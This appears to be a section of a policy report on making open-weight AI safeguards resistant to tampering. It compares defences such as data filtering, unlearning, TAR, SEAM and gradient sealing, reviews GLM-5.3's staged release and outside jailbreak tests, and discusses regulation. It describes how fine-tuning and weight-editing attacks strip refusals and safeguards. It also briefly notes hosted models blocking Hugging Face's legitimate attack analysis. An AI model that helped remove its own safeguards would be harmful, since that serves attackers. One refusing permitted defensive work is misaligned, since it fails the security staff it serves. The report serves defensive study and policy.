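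λ_TR × E[L_TR(attack(θ))] + λ_retain × L_retain(θ)

The expression attack(θ) means the weights after a simulated attack. L_TR, the tamper-resistance loss, is a penalty that is high when the attacked model still shows the dangerous ability. E is the average over different simulated attacks, used so that the model does not learn to resist only one. L_retain is a penalty for losing useful abilities. The two λ values are fixed numbers that set how much each penalty counts. For dangerous knowledge, the researchers used 4 for tamper resistance and 1 for usefulness.

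The second penalty has two parts:

L_retain(θ) = L_LM(θ) + ‖h_θ(x) − h_θ₀(x)‖²

L_LM measures how badly the model predicts harmless text. The other part measures how much the model's internal activity on harmless text x differs from that of the starting model, θ₀. It discourages changes that disturb the model's internal processing but don't yet affect its predictions.

The researchers first tried an L_TR that rewards the defender whenever the attacker's training goes badly, but the model learned to disrupt only the first few steps of an attack, and the attacker soon recovered. A penalty that pushes the attacked model towards uncertainty, so that it spreads its predictions across many possible words, worked better. By the end of training, it was effective throughout the simulated attack.

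TAR also takes a shortcut in the outer update by treating the attack as a fixed shift added to the weights. Calculating exactly how a small change in the original weights would alter the result of a whole attack would take too much computation. The shortcut makes training practical, but it trains the model against an attacker who does not respond to its defences.

TAR did far better than unlearning in tests by its own designers, who attacked the model in 28 ways, mostly for 1,000 steps but sometimes for 5,000. After the attacks, the model averaged 31.3% on dangerous questions about biology, 27.6% on chemistry and 29.5% on cybersecurity, all close to the scores expected from guessing. TAR was much less effective at preserving refusals. After attacks, the protected model answered 63.9% of harmful requests, compared with 72.5% for a model with ordinary refusal training.

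The model that TAR protected against biology questions scored 54.9% on other subjects, down from 67.3%. TAR also takes a lot of computing because every round includes a complete small attack. Even with one attack per round, the developer has to run 48,000 attack steps. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their comparison partly because it took so much computing and was difficult to get working.

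TAR's designers expected later work to easily fix its failure against one low-compute form of fine-tuning, but outside researchers instead found more problems. In the retests by Qi and colleagues described earlier, TAR resisted some attacks mainly by disrupting their first few steps, a weakness its designers had tried to avoid. TAR also trains models to resist only fine-tuning, so it does not protect against attacks that edit a model's internal activity.

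Simulating attacks is a sensible way to build a defence, but how well the defence works depends on which attacks the developer simulates. An attacker can read the published method and choose a different attack.

### Models that break when someone retrains them

Some researchers accept that they cannot stop an attacker from changing a model's weights, so they try to make the altered model worthless. Kuo and colleagues describe the aim as making harmful fine-tuning backfire. SEAM, the best-known defence of this kind, trains a model so that changes that make it better at harmful tasks make it worse at everything.

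A model that self-destructs when someone tries to remove its safeguards is appealing because a criminal has little use for a model that can no longer write a coherent sentence. But an attacker who ruins one copy can download the weights again and try a gentler attack, or stop just before the damage sets in. The model therefore has to break down under every workable attack, including those that mix harmful and harmless data to preserve its general ability.

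The defence also must not break the model when honest users fine-tune it. A hospital that adapts a model to its own records on infectious disease will use text that resembles dangerous biology. If this text triggers the defence, the hospital gets a broken model and may not know why. A developer considering this method should test ordinary fine-tuning on subjects close to the forbidden one, where the defence is most likely to be triggered by mistake.

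Outside researchers have already bypassed SEAM. The editing attack by Kuo and colleagues, described earlier, got a protected model with 8 billion parameters to answer most harmful requests. The attack did not trigger SEAM because it involved no training.

### Gradient sealing

A newer proposal is meant to block the learning itself. Fine-tuning uses a calculation called the gradient to determine how to change each weight to improve the model's answers. If the gradient for some weights is close to zero, training hardly changes them.

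Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, use this fact to protect a model before release. They argue that unlearning changes what a model answers but leaves it just as ready to learn the answers again. Their method fine-tunes a temporary copy on forbidden material and records which of its internal units become more active. It then discards the copy and trains those units in the original model to stay in a range where their output barely responds to changes in their input. This weakens the gradients passing through them, so an attacker's training should have less effect. Two further terms in the training objective suppress forbidden answers and preserve useful ones.

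The researchers tested six models with 1 billion to 9 billion parameters on facts about invented authors, which none of the models had learned. They also tested a 7-billion-parameter model on dangerous biology and cybersecurity questions. To keep the comparison fair, they adjusted every defence so that the model kept at least 95% of its usefulness.

The sealed model's lead over older methods is narrow. After a fine-tuning attack, it answered 34.1% of the biology questions correctly, compared with 34.8% for RMU, the older unlearning method, and 65.4% for the unprotected model. The attack lasted only 150 steps. Tamirisa and colleagues had shown that longer attacks largely defeat RMU, so this one was probably too weak to distinguish a durable defence from a fragile one.

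More worryingly, sealing did not help the largest model, which has 9 billion parameters, when the attacker's facts differed from those the defender had used. At a fixed point in the attack, the sealed model scored 92.9% on a measure of how much of the forbidden text it could reproduce, slightly worse than the 90.9% for a model with no defence. Sealing cut the score to 45.1% when both sides used the same facts, but a real developer will not know exactly what data an attacker has.

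Sealing is also partial. In one model, it reduced the selected units' average responsiveness to forbidden material by about 24%, so most of the training signal could still get through. The paper tests the method only against its designers' own attacks, all of which use ordinary fine-tuning. Because the method aims to weaken gradients, there is little reason to expect it to stop an attack that does not use them.

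### How the methods compare

For each method, the table lists the largest language model in the studies above and the most informative result. The figures come from different tests, so they do not give a precise ranking of the methods.

| Method | Largest model | Resistance to tampering | Cost to useful ability | Who has attacked it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | 6.9 billion parameters | Over ten times the fine-tuning that post-training safeguards resisted | None seen outside biology | Several teams, each using models it had trained |
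| Removable modules | 5 billion | Similar to filtering | Learning about 6% slower in one study | Designers |
| Suppression during pre-training | 1 billion | 20 times the fine-tuning needed after filtering, but only 2.1 million tokens | Some loss in biology | Designers |
| Unlearning (RMU) | 9 billion | Biology score back to 57.7% on average in a model with 8 billion | 1.5 points in the same model | Many outsiders |
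| TAR | 8 billion | Biology score of 31.3% in designers' tests, above 60% in a retest | 12.4 points | Several outside teams |
| Self-destruction (SEAM) | 8 billion | Harmful answers up from 2% to 73% without any training | May damage honest users' adapted copies | Outsiders |
| Gradient sealing | 9 billion | About the same as RMU in a short attack | Up to 5% allowed | Designers |

Methods that act before or during pre-training have the best evidence, especially data filtering, but they are also the hardest to adopt late. A developer that has finished training can still add unlearning or TAR within days or weeks, but neither is likely to withstand a capable attacker. None of the methods has been tested on frontier models, and the largest open-weight models are more than a hundred times the size of most of the models in the table.

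### Biology, hacking and sexual imagery

How well a developer can remove a dangerous ability depends partly on how separate it is from useful ones. O'Brien and colleagues distinguish knowledge from propensities. Knowledge consists of precise facts that appear in a small share of documents, so a model trained without those documents is unlikely to work the facts out. A propensity is a tendency to behave in some way, such as being abusive or complying with harmful requests. It does not depend on particular facts, and filtering training data has done much less to prevent it. In some studies, models trained without toxic text were easier to trick than ordinary ones.

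Filtering is most promising for dangerous biology, because much of that knowledge is specialised. Still, the boundary between dangerous and useful knowledge is blurred. Research on how viruses spread also helps people develop vaccines, and in all the medical experiments above, filtering made models somewhat worse at neighbouring parts of biology. A developer can choose a wide filter, which removes more of what legitimate researchers need, or a narrow one, which leaves the model with more knowledge closely related to what was removed. Casper and colleagues report that filtering seems to work better for whole fields of science than for very narrow topics.

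The skills used in cyberattacks are harder to separate from useful ones because defenders need them too. In the electricity example, the dangerous step is moving unnoticed from an employee's account to the systems that control the equipment. A developer could remove hacking guides from the training data, but the model would still learn how networks, passwords and monitoring software work, and how to write programs and correct its own mistakes. Removing all that would ruin the model for ordinary programmers and for the people who protect the network.

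Roland and colleagues showed that removing cybersecurity papers makes a model worse at predicting such papers, but this is not evidence that the model would be worse at breaking into a network. TAR's low scores on cybersecurity questions have the same limitation. For cyber misuse, a developer therefore needs to run practical tests on the filtered model after it has been tampered with, and should expect filtering to achieve less than it does in biology.

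Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Keeping illegal images out of the training data is essential but may not be enough, because image models can combine ideas they learned from separate, lawful pictures. More reliable prevention would require developers to exclude a much wider category, such as all sexual content. That would affect some lawful art and medical uses, though the loss would be small for many products.

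The harm from abusive imagery is also more immediate, because the model's output is itself the harm. Someone who gets biological advice from a model still has to do difficult laboratory work, which leaves other chances to stop them. A safeguard that only makes misuse slower or less reliable is therefore less useful against abusive imagery than it is in biology.

### What a developer can truthfully promise

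A developer that publishes a model's weights can describe what it left out of the training data, which attacks the model withstood and what its safeguards do not protect against, but it cannot truthfully promise that those safeguards are permanent.

Suppose a developer filters dangerous biology from its training data and commissions two outside teams to attack the finished model. It might then publish a statement like this:

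> We removed documents on the listed topics before training. Two outside teams, each with $20,000 and 300 million tokens of relevant text, did not bring the model above our biology threshold. The model can still use dangerous text that a user supplies, and we do not claim it would withstand a larger attack.

This is a modest claim, but an outsider could check it. The developer would have to run the tests on its own model. Hossain and colleagues found that further training after pre-training appeared to have opposite effects on tamper resistance in two model families, Llama 3 and Qwen3. A good result for one model is therefore weak evidence about another, even if both developers used the same method.

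The statement should also separate the cost of computing from the cost of data. For a filtered language model of modest size, the computing may cost less than $100, while an attacker who has to collect the data may need tens of thousands of dollars and expert help. The second figure is a better measure of protection on the day of release, but it could fall to almost nothing if someone publishes a suitable data set or a copy of the model with the knowledge restored.

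None of these methods yet justifies relying on the weights alone for a model whose unprotected version is far above a danger threshold. They are more useful for a model close to the threshold, where a moderate, well-tested reduction in capability could be enough to keep it below. Filtering can also help a developer whose current model is below the threshold keep its next model there, if it plans the filter before training begins.

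## Deciding how to release weights and what can be done afterwards

After measuring what its model can do and how long its safeguards last, a developer still has to decide who gets the weights and when. It can publish a hosted model's weights later, but it can't make published weights private again. Waiting too long means losing some months of benefits, while publishing too early can do permanent harm. A developer that is unsure should therefore usually start with narrow access and widen it.

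### Options between hosting and free download

Özcan and colleagues object to treating release as a choice between open and closed. They propose tiers of access, which widen as the evidence of safety improves. The main options are:

| Option | Benefits of openness it keeps | What the developer can still correct |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting only | People can use and test the product, but not study or run the weights | Filters, weights and access |
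| Deeper access for vetted testers | Outside scrutiny and some research | The same, if the weights stay on its machines |
| Download for approved users | Research, private use and local defence, for those users | Who gets the next copy; existing copies only if users cooperate |
| Weights published after a delay | All of them, later | Everything until publication, then only future versions |
| Immediate free download | All of them | Only future versions |

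Outside scrutiny is the easiest benefit of open weights to keep without publishing them, because auditors can examine the weights on the developer's machines. But the developer chooses the auditors and may overlook someone who would have found a flaw. Users who want privacy or local defence need a copy on their own premises, which a gated download can provide. Any restriction reduces competition, because a developer has little reason to approve access for its rivals.

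Gated download fails if even one approved organisation leaks the weights. Suppose each has a 1% chance per year of doing so, independently of the others. With 20 organisations, the chance of at least one leak in a year is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. With 500, it is over 99%. Gating can work for a small group of researchers or defenders, but a developer with hundreds of recipients should assume that the weights will become public.

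Licence terms add little protection. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that people used Meta's open-weight models for Chinese military purposes, which the licence explicitly prohibited.

### Green, yellow and red zones

The framework that Concordia AI and Z.AI published in November 2026 turns these options into a decision rule. Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones:

- In the green zone, the remaining risk is broadly acceptable even if someone strips the safeguards or fine-tunes the model for harm. The developer can publish the weights, with documentation and a way to collect reports of problems.
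- In the yellow zone, the risk is tolerable only if the developer and the sites that host models take extra measures. The developer restricts or stages the release, for example by giving vetted researchers access or by hosting the model while it evaluates an open release.
- In the red zone, the model has crossed a "red line" for a particular field, such as cyber offence or biological threats. The developer suspends or postpones the release and assesses the model again.

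If the developer in the electricity example used its 10% threshold as a red line, the model without safeguards would be in the red zone at 20%. The hypothetical version with a well-tested safeguard is harder to classify because it stayed at 4% against two teams with $20,000 each, but nobody has tested it against a team with a larger budget. The developer could reasonably treat that version as yellow and give it to electricity companies and security firms while a better-funded team attacks it.

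The yellow zone is the least satisfactory part of the scheme. A staged release that ends in free download leaves the developer with no more control than an immediate one, so staging helps only if something changes between the first stage and the last. For example, the developer might obtain better evidence, or defenders might fix the systems at risk. The framework would be more useful if developers following it wrote down, before the first stage, what would have to happen before the last one.

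### The staged release of GLM-5.3

Tse and colleagues offer Z.AI's GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release. Z.AI announced the model on August 14, 2026, and held back the weights for about two weeks. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, quoted by Baptista and Chen in Reuters, said he knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly justifying such a delay on safety grounds.

The reason was a jump in hacking ability. Z.AI's model card, *GLM-5.3*, reports that cyber capability "developed faster than we expected" as the company extended the model's training. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%, compared with 24.4% for GLM-5.2 and 78.0% for Anthropic's Fable 5.

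According to *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3, Edging Past Western Rivals* (2026), which uses Z.AI's Chinese name, the outside testers included researchers from Tsinghua and Nankai universities and security specialists from Qi An Xin, Venustech, Tencent Xuanwu Lab, DarkNavy, CyberKunlun and Cloudbreak. Tse and colleagues describe a release that began with vetted security partners, then moved to wider access and an API, and ended with the weights. But SiliconANGLE reported at launch that the model was already available to subscribers to Z.AI's coding service. The two accounts could both be right if subscribers got a more restricted version, since Z.AI planned to reserve the most sensitive cyber functions for verified users. After the weights appeared on Hugging Face on August 28, Z.AI could enforce that restriction only on its own service.

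Z.AI published a good deal about the model's capabilities, including test scores, and opened a site to disclose security flaws that its models had found. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* reports 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects. The company also described its safeguards, which included filters for risky requests, monitoring and refusal training. But the model card does not include refusal rates, results from fine-tuning attacks or findings from the extra two weeks of testing. In the German trade article *GLM-5.3*, Cornelißen (2026) concludes that outsiders cannot judge what the delay achieved.

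The licence's only safety condition is that a company with more than $10 billion in revenue over 12 months must pass a safety review by Z.AI before selling access to the model. This covers the largest cloud providers, which already have staff and reputations to protect, but not a small host that offers the model without filters.

Outside tests followed quickly. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published its assessment on September 17. Twelve days later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. The same attacks failed against Anthropic's safeguarded Claude models. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.AI, so the comparison deserves some caution. But Z.AI has published nothing that contradicts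 the figures, which suggest the refusals were still weak after two weeks of strengthening.

In October the security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result it had recorded for an open model (AsiaOne, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, 2026). Japan's AI Safety Institute published its own test on October 30, finding that the model's ability to develop attack code was more than double its predecessor's (日本時事新聞, *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価*, 2026).

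Z.AI's release was more careful than most. It gave some defenders a head start, and the company disclosed an uncomfortable result. But Z.AI never showed what an attacker could do with the weights, which leaves a large gap in the evidence that the model was safe to publish.

### How far open-weight models trail hosted ones

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) estimates how far open-weight models lag behind hosted ones by comparing them with earlier hosted models that performed about as well. On 70 short cyber tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched the best models from four months earlier. On a longer test, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got as far as a model released almost seven months before it. AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months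 for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is consistent with this. It found that GLM-5.2, released in June, was similar to a model from February in cyber capabilities and to one from December in overall capabilities.

AISI warned that its figures did not predict whether open models would reproduce the large jump in hacking ability that the hosted models Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. The open model GLM-5.3 has now come close to matching that jump. Fasano and colleagues liken its ability to build complete attacks to that of Mythos Preview, which puts the lag at four to five months when Z.AI published the weights. GLM-5.3 remains well behind the best hosted models at developing attacks. AISI's simulated networks also have no active defenders, so these results don't show how the models would perform against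 a well-protected company.

These figures are for cyber capabilities only. The lag in biology could be longer or shorter.

### The case for wide release

Z.AI argues that defenders need the same tools as attackers. "An open world cannot have only open attack surfaces," the company wrote in a statement quoted in Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Large companies can join a vetted programme for restricted models, but many small security teams and volunteer programmers cannot. Hosted models blocked Hugging Face's analysis of an attack in July, so its staff finished the work with GLM-5.2 on their own machines.

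Users' independence from the provider also matters, and AISI notes that a provider cannot change or withdraw an open-weight model once someone is using it. A hospital or government outside the United States that relied on Fable 5 lost it for almost three weeks in June because of a decision in Washington. An American company cannot remove that risk by promising to host its models carefully.

Supporters of release can also argue that if another developer will publish a comparable model within months, one company's restraint gives up real benefits for a brief delay. Running a frontier model also still requires expensive hardware. Cornelißen calculates that even the most compressed copy of GLM-5.3 is 217 gigabytes, and that a computer costing a little over €10,000 could just about load a better copy. Anyone with that much money could already pay for a hosted model.

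Some alarms have been premature. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, cites a joint American and British test in which Kimi K3, an earlier open-weight model, did not achieve the most serious kind of break-in on any of ExploitBench's 41 tasks. The most capable hosted models, with their safeguards off, did so on an average of 20. Kimi's result was reassuring in July but is less so now, because GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% in Z.AI's comparison, where Kimi scored only 32.2%.

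### The case for restraint

A hosted model and an open one with the same ability pose different risks. Fasano and colleagues argue that GLM-5.3's weak safeguards significantly increase what malicious hackers can do, although they accept that defenders benefit as well. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe argues that most of the criminal economy is not held back by any single task, but that a capable assistant used privately, with nobody monitoring it, could help with many tasks at once.

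The low price of some open-weight models adds to the problem. In AISI's tests, one long attempt on a simulated network cost about $85 with the hosted models it used for comparison, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model was weaker, but an attacker could make about 70 times as many attempts with it as with the hosted models for the same money, which may make up for the difference.

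The lag gives defenders time to prepare. Anthropic gave trusted defenders early access to Mythos Preview, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had a comparable model. If the lag is four months, defenders have that long to find such flaws, write the fixes and persuade organisations to install them. Z.AI's two weeks added only about an eighth to that time, while an extra three months would have nearly doubled it.

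The two sides disagree partly about what baseline to use when measuring a release's marginal risk. If the safeguards on hosted models work, criminals cannot make full use of those models, and the fair comparison is with the best open model already available. By that measure, GLM-5.3 was a large step. If skilled attackers can routinely get past hosted safeguards, the release added less risk. The tests described earlier suggest that the added risk lies between these two cases, since experts usually get past hosted safeguards but need hours or days.

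The case for withholding weights is stronger than the case for releasing them when a model is well ahead of every other open model in a dangerous field, because defenders can get much of the benefit through gated access while they fix the problems they find with it. The case for withholding weakens quickly once a comparable model is public, and it is weak from the start for models that were never ahead. But gated access doesn't help people who don't want to depend on a foreign company's approval, and advocates of withholding weights have offered them little.

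### Tracking copies after publication

Once the weights are public, the developer can still learn something about how people use them, and hosting sites are the best place to look. Soon after release, the model card for GLM-5.3 listed three fine-tuned versions, 37 compressed ones, and 410,074 downloads in a month. A developer could run its threshold tests on the most popular modified copies and on any advertised as having their refusals removed. These tests would show whether someone had made the model more capable, rather than just more compliant, but they would miss copies shared privately.

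Developers can also watch for misuse indirectly. Many people use open-weight models through hosting companies, including Z.AI itself, and abuse on those services is some evidence of how others misuse downloaded copies. This evidence is imperfect because the most careful criminals are the least likely to use a service that keeps records. Tse and colleagues therefore suggest that developers and hosts share warnings and incident reports.

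Fingerprints and watermarks help trace a copy to its source. A fingerprint might be an unusual reply to a secret prompt, and a watermark is a hidden pattern in the weights or in the text the model writes. An investigator who finds a criminal service could use either to identify the published model it runs. Neither reveals who operates the service, since everyone downloads the same file. In a gated release, the developer could mark each recipient's copy differently to trace a leak. Tse and colleagues caution that someone who makes an effort can defeat both methods.

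### Retesting an old model

GLM-5.3 shows how quickly a test of published weights can go out of date. It has the same base model as GLM-5.2, whose weights Z.AI had published in June. More training alone raised the number of attack-development tasks completed in two hours from 29 to 105. Any organisation with enough skill and computing power could, in principle, have trained the public GLM-5.2 weights in a similar way. Few could have matched Z.AI's training, but a fine-tuning test in June, using the methods available then, would probably have underestimated what those weights made possible by August.

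Tse and colleagues recommend repeating the affected tests after any material change in training methods, tools or the way a model is released. They mean changes the developer makes, but the same triggers suit a model that is already public. A developer should retest when someone publishes a much better harness, a new training method or a data set that could restore knowledge the developer had filtered out. It could reasonably stop when newer open-weight models are clearly more capable in the relevant field, because an attacker would then use those instead.

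Such tests need not cost much to run. AISI estimates $46 per attempt, so ten attempts on a simulated network with a model like GLM-5.2 would cost less than $500 in computing. Building the network and fine-tuning the model cost far more, but the developer should already have paid for most of that before release.

### Warnings, takedowns and the failure of recall

If a model tests badly after its weights are published, the first step is to issue warnings. A useful warning identifies the exposed systems and what defenders should do, without giving attackers enough detail to exploit them. Z.AI's "Open Source Shield" programme, which audits selected open-source projects, could provide such warnings both before and after a release. Warnings work unusually well for software flaws because someone can fix them. It is less obvious whom to warn when a model gives competent help with a biological weapon,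 although companies that make DNA to order could tighten their screening.

The developer can also ask hosting sites to remove the weights or the most dangerous modified copies, and governments may be able to order their removal. Removal makes a model harder for people with little skill to find, but it also breaks ordinary users' software and takes away a convenient source of the file that outside researchers are trying to test.

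None of these measures can recall a model the way a car maker recalls a car. A car maker can reach most owners, who want a safe car, and repair the defect. People who downloaded a model may be impossible to identify, and those who intend harm have good reason to keep it. If GLM-5.3's 410,074 downloads had each produced a separate copy and 99.9% of those copies disappeared, about 410 would remain, and any one of them would be enough to supply the rest of the world again. The real number of copies is smaller, since one person may download a model many times.

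A corrected version doesn't solve the problem either. Tse and colleagues point out that it works only if the people running the model choose to install it.

A duty to test after release therefore cannot make a published model safe, but it can change what the developer does next. If a developer learns that cheap fine-tuning takes its model over a threshold, it should hold back the more capable successor it planned to publish and correct any public claim about the model's safeguards that is no longer true. If tests of successive models show that they keep crossing thresholds within months of being released as safe, the developer's safety margins are too small.

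Such a duty would also be easier to verify than most, because anyone who doubts a developer's result can download the same weights and repeat the test. CAISI published its tests of GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 about three weeks after each set of weights came out, and Anthropic, a direct competitor of the developer, could run its own.

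## Writing minimum standards into law

A minimum standard shifts decisions from developers to the people who draft it. The drafters must decide which developers the standard covers, how it applies to people who modify models, what it requires and who can change it later.

### Whom to cover

Computing power is the easiest trigger to apply because a developer knows roughly how much a training run will use before it begins. But like revenue, it is an imperfect guide to danger. A spending threshold covers a well-funded laboratory that gives its weights away, but not a company that builds a dangerous model cheaply by distillation.

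Capability is the criterion closest to what a legislator cares about. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses a capability-based definition in its draft guidance, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025). The definition covers large general-purpose models that perform at a high level on tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A model counts even if it has safeguards meant to block that use. This suits open-weight models because a developer cannot avoid the definition by adding refusals that others will remove. But a developer cannot know whether its model meets the definition until it has tested the model, so capability alone cannot determine who has to test.

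A law can combine the two triggers, using computing power or spending to determine who must run inexpensive tests, and the test results to determine who has heavier duties. The first trigger could then be low, perhaps the EU's 10²⁵ operations, because a clearly harmless model would need nothing beyond these tests. It should also cover models distilled from a covered model, as New York's 2025 bill did.

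*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) comments on a federal law that OpenAI proposed in June 2026. It warns that audits and tests before release can act as a "tollbooth" for a start-up about to cross the threshold. The burden depends on where the threshold is and who pays. A government could remove much of the expense by building the simulated networks needed for testing and letting small companies use them.

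Officials should also be able to lower the thresholds, which the FRONTIER Act would not allow. Even an increase could not take effect until at least 180 days after publication.

### Whether to cover people who modify models

The law should require a model's original developer to test for whatever others could cheaply turn the model into, as SB 1047 would have done. If the developer has done so, the law can exempt a firm that later adapts the model for customer service, because that firm adds little risk that the tests did not account for, even if its extra training weakens some refusals.

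A law should cover anyone who trains a model towards a listed dangerous capability, or removes its safeguards, and then distributes the result. The European guidelines do not cover most of these people because they classify a modification by the computing power it uses. A law can instead define them by their actions.

The FRONTIER Act does not make clear whether a small firm that fine-tunes a published frontier model must count the original developer's training run towards its own computing total. In the U.S. House of Representatives text, the computing used for a frontier model includes the original training run and any fine-tuning "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". If the earlier run counts, the firm would have to publish a transparency report, because that duty applies to frontier developers of any size. Congress could clarify this by adding a sentence to the bill.

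### Process, method and result

A law can require a process, a method or a result. For the attack on an electricity company, a process standard might require the developer to assess whether its model could help, record its reasoning and have a senior manager review it. A method standard might require 200 attempts on a simulated, monitored company network, using a version of the model that does not refuse. A result standard might forbid release if the model reaches the control systems in more than 10% of attempts.

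Process standards last longest because they do not depend on a particular test, but a developer can complete every step and still release a dangerous model. Requiring only a test method has a similar weakness, because the developer can report a very bad score and proceed anyway. If the law requires only a result, the developer has an incentive to choose a test network that is difficult for its model.

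For the few capabilities that testers can measure well, a standard therefore needs to specify both a method and a result. For the others, the best available standard may be a process. The statute can set out the duties, and a schedule that an agency can amend can list the networks, budgets and percentages.

The standard also needs a consequence for failure. Under OpenAI's proposal, a government centre would have to evaluate each frontier model before release, but it could not block the release, and the developer could go ahead if the evaluation ran late. By contrast, Khan notes, Anthropic proposed eight days later to let the government block or reverse a deployment that failed its tests.

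### Four ways to set the level

Legislators have four main techniques for deciding how much testing or protection is enough.

| Technique | Who sets the level | How it changes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow your own policy | The developer | The developer rewrites the policy | A weak policy is enough |
| State of the art | The best current practice | Automatically | Vague, and the best may be inadequate |
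| Agency rules | An official, after public comment | The agency issues a new rule | Delay, and pressure from the companies covered |
| Outside standard | A standards body | The law adopts a new edition | The standard may be voluntary or unfinished |

A duty on developers to publish and follow their own policies can start almost immediately. Khan thinks transparency requirements are the part of OpenAI's plan that would be easiest for a government to build, because company frameworks, SB 53 and the European code already provide templates. The duty is therefore a sensible first stage, but it sets no minimum standard.

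A "state of the art" standard keeps pace with research without new legislation. It works better for tests than for safeguards. If a better way of eliciting dangerous capabilities appears, the developer has to use it in testing. But the best safeguard for published weights is probably data filtering, which an attacker with suitable data might reverse for less than $100 in a model of modest size. A developer could use a state-of-the-art safeguard and still publish a model that others could cheaply make dangerous, so the law has to set the level of protection in some other way.

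The FRONTIER Act would give the Under Secretary 180 days to issue minimum requirements through the usual federal process of publishing a proposal and considering comments on it. Large developers would need a framework within a year of enactment, so they would have about six months to comply if the rules came out on time. The rules would have to address every topic on the bill's list for frameworks. That list includes the effectiveness of mitigations but does not mention outsiders fine-tuning a released model, so an Under Secretary could fulfil the duty without addressing tamper resistance.

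The deadline is also optimistic. In 2022 Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, and Khan points out that four years later the government still had not settled which incidents must be reported. A drafter can protect against such delays by including in the statute a default standard that applies until the agency issues its own. If the law will displace state rules, it can also keep them in force until the federal rules take effect, since developers could otherwise spend years subject to neither.

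An agency that can revise its standards is also exposed to constant lobbying, especially by companies that know more about the technology than it does. Requiring the agency to take public comment and give reasons offers some protection but slows it down. Z.AI's open-weight models became much better at hacking in about two months, less time than most rules take. One compromise is to let the agency tighten the standards immediately when it has evidence of a new attack. The change would expire unless the agency completed the normal procedure within a year.

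### NIST AI 800-1 as an outside standard

The NIST guidance quoted above, AI 800-1, is the obvious American candidate for an outside standard, but it is not ready for this use. NIST published a second draft in January 2025, after receiving comments from more than 70 experts on the first, and still listed no final version in early December 2026. The body that wrote it has changed its name twice. NIST's description of its work under the current name, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, refers to voluntary standards and voluntary testing agreements. A law that made the guidance binding would give CAISSI a role it was not set up to perform.

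The draft contains useful advice on open weights. It recommends that developers:

- consider offering a model through a programming interface, or to a limited audience, before publishing the weights;
- remember that publication severely limits their options for withdrawing or changing the model;
- consider training methods that make it harder for later fine-tuning to remove safeguards;
- test safeguards against attackers with each level of access, up to the weights themselves, and find the lowest level at which an attack works;
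- leave a margin of safety for what attackers may learn after release.

The guidance does not tell developers how well safeguards must resist removal, or when to keep the weights private. Much of its advice is only to "consider" a measure, so a statute requiring developers to follow it might achieve very little. A developer could consider a staged release, reject it in a memo and publish the weights the same day. The guidance also applies only to marginal risk, so a law that adopted it whole would have the same problem with small increases in risk that compound.

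The lists of records that developers should keep would work much better as law. For each red-team exercise, NIST suggests recording the goal, the testers' expertise, and the time, resources and access they had. For capability tests, it suggests a description detailed enough for someone else to reproduce them. New York's legislature passed a similar duty in 2025 and then repealed it. A drafter who wanted to bring it back could use the wording in AI 800-1.

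NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invites comments until February 22, 2027, on a draft guide to measuring uplift ("SI" stands for super intelligence). A clause could also take standard names for attacks from a draft catalogue of attacks on AI systems, which NIST (2026) announced in November. The catalogue concentrates on attacks against AI agents, however, so a clause about published weights should still list the kinds of tampering it covers.

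A law that refers to an outside standard must also identify the edition. A fixed edition goes out of date, while a reference to "the latest version" lets the standards body change the law without a vote or a public procedure. It is safer for the agency to adopt each new edition by rule and leave out the parts that do not work as legal obligations.

### How other laws deal with removal

Lawmakers have required other protections that resist removal. California's AI Transparency Act requires large providers of tools that generate images, video or audio to put a hidden mark in the content identifying it as AI-generated, and to let users add a visible one. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.3* requires the visible mark to be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", to the extent this is technically feasible. The California Legislature's *California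 AI Transparency Act* applies the same words to the hidden mark. These duties took effect in August 2026, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026).

The section does not define "extraordinarily difficult" or specify for whom, and with what tools, removal must be difficult. The feasibility exception is tolerable for marks, because a weak mark on a picture is better than none, but it would be a mistake in a rule about dangerous capabilities. If no known safeguard could withstand a capable attacker, the developer would only have to do what was feasible and could still publish the model.

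The act's rule for hosting sites is a better template. From January 1, 2027, a site that hosts AI systems for download may not knowingly offer one that does not place the required marks. A similar rule could bar sites from knowingly offering copies of a model with its safeguards removed, if the model is dangerous without them. The rule would not cover copies that people share privately.

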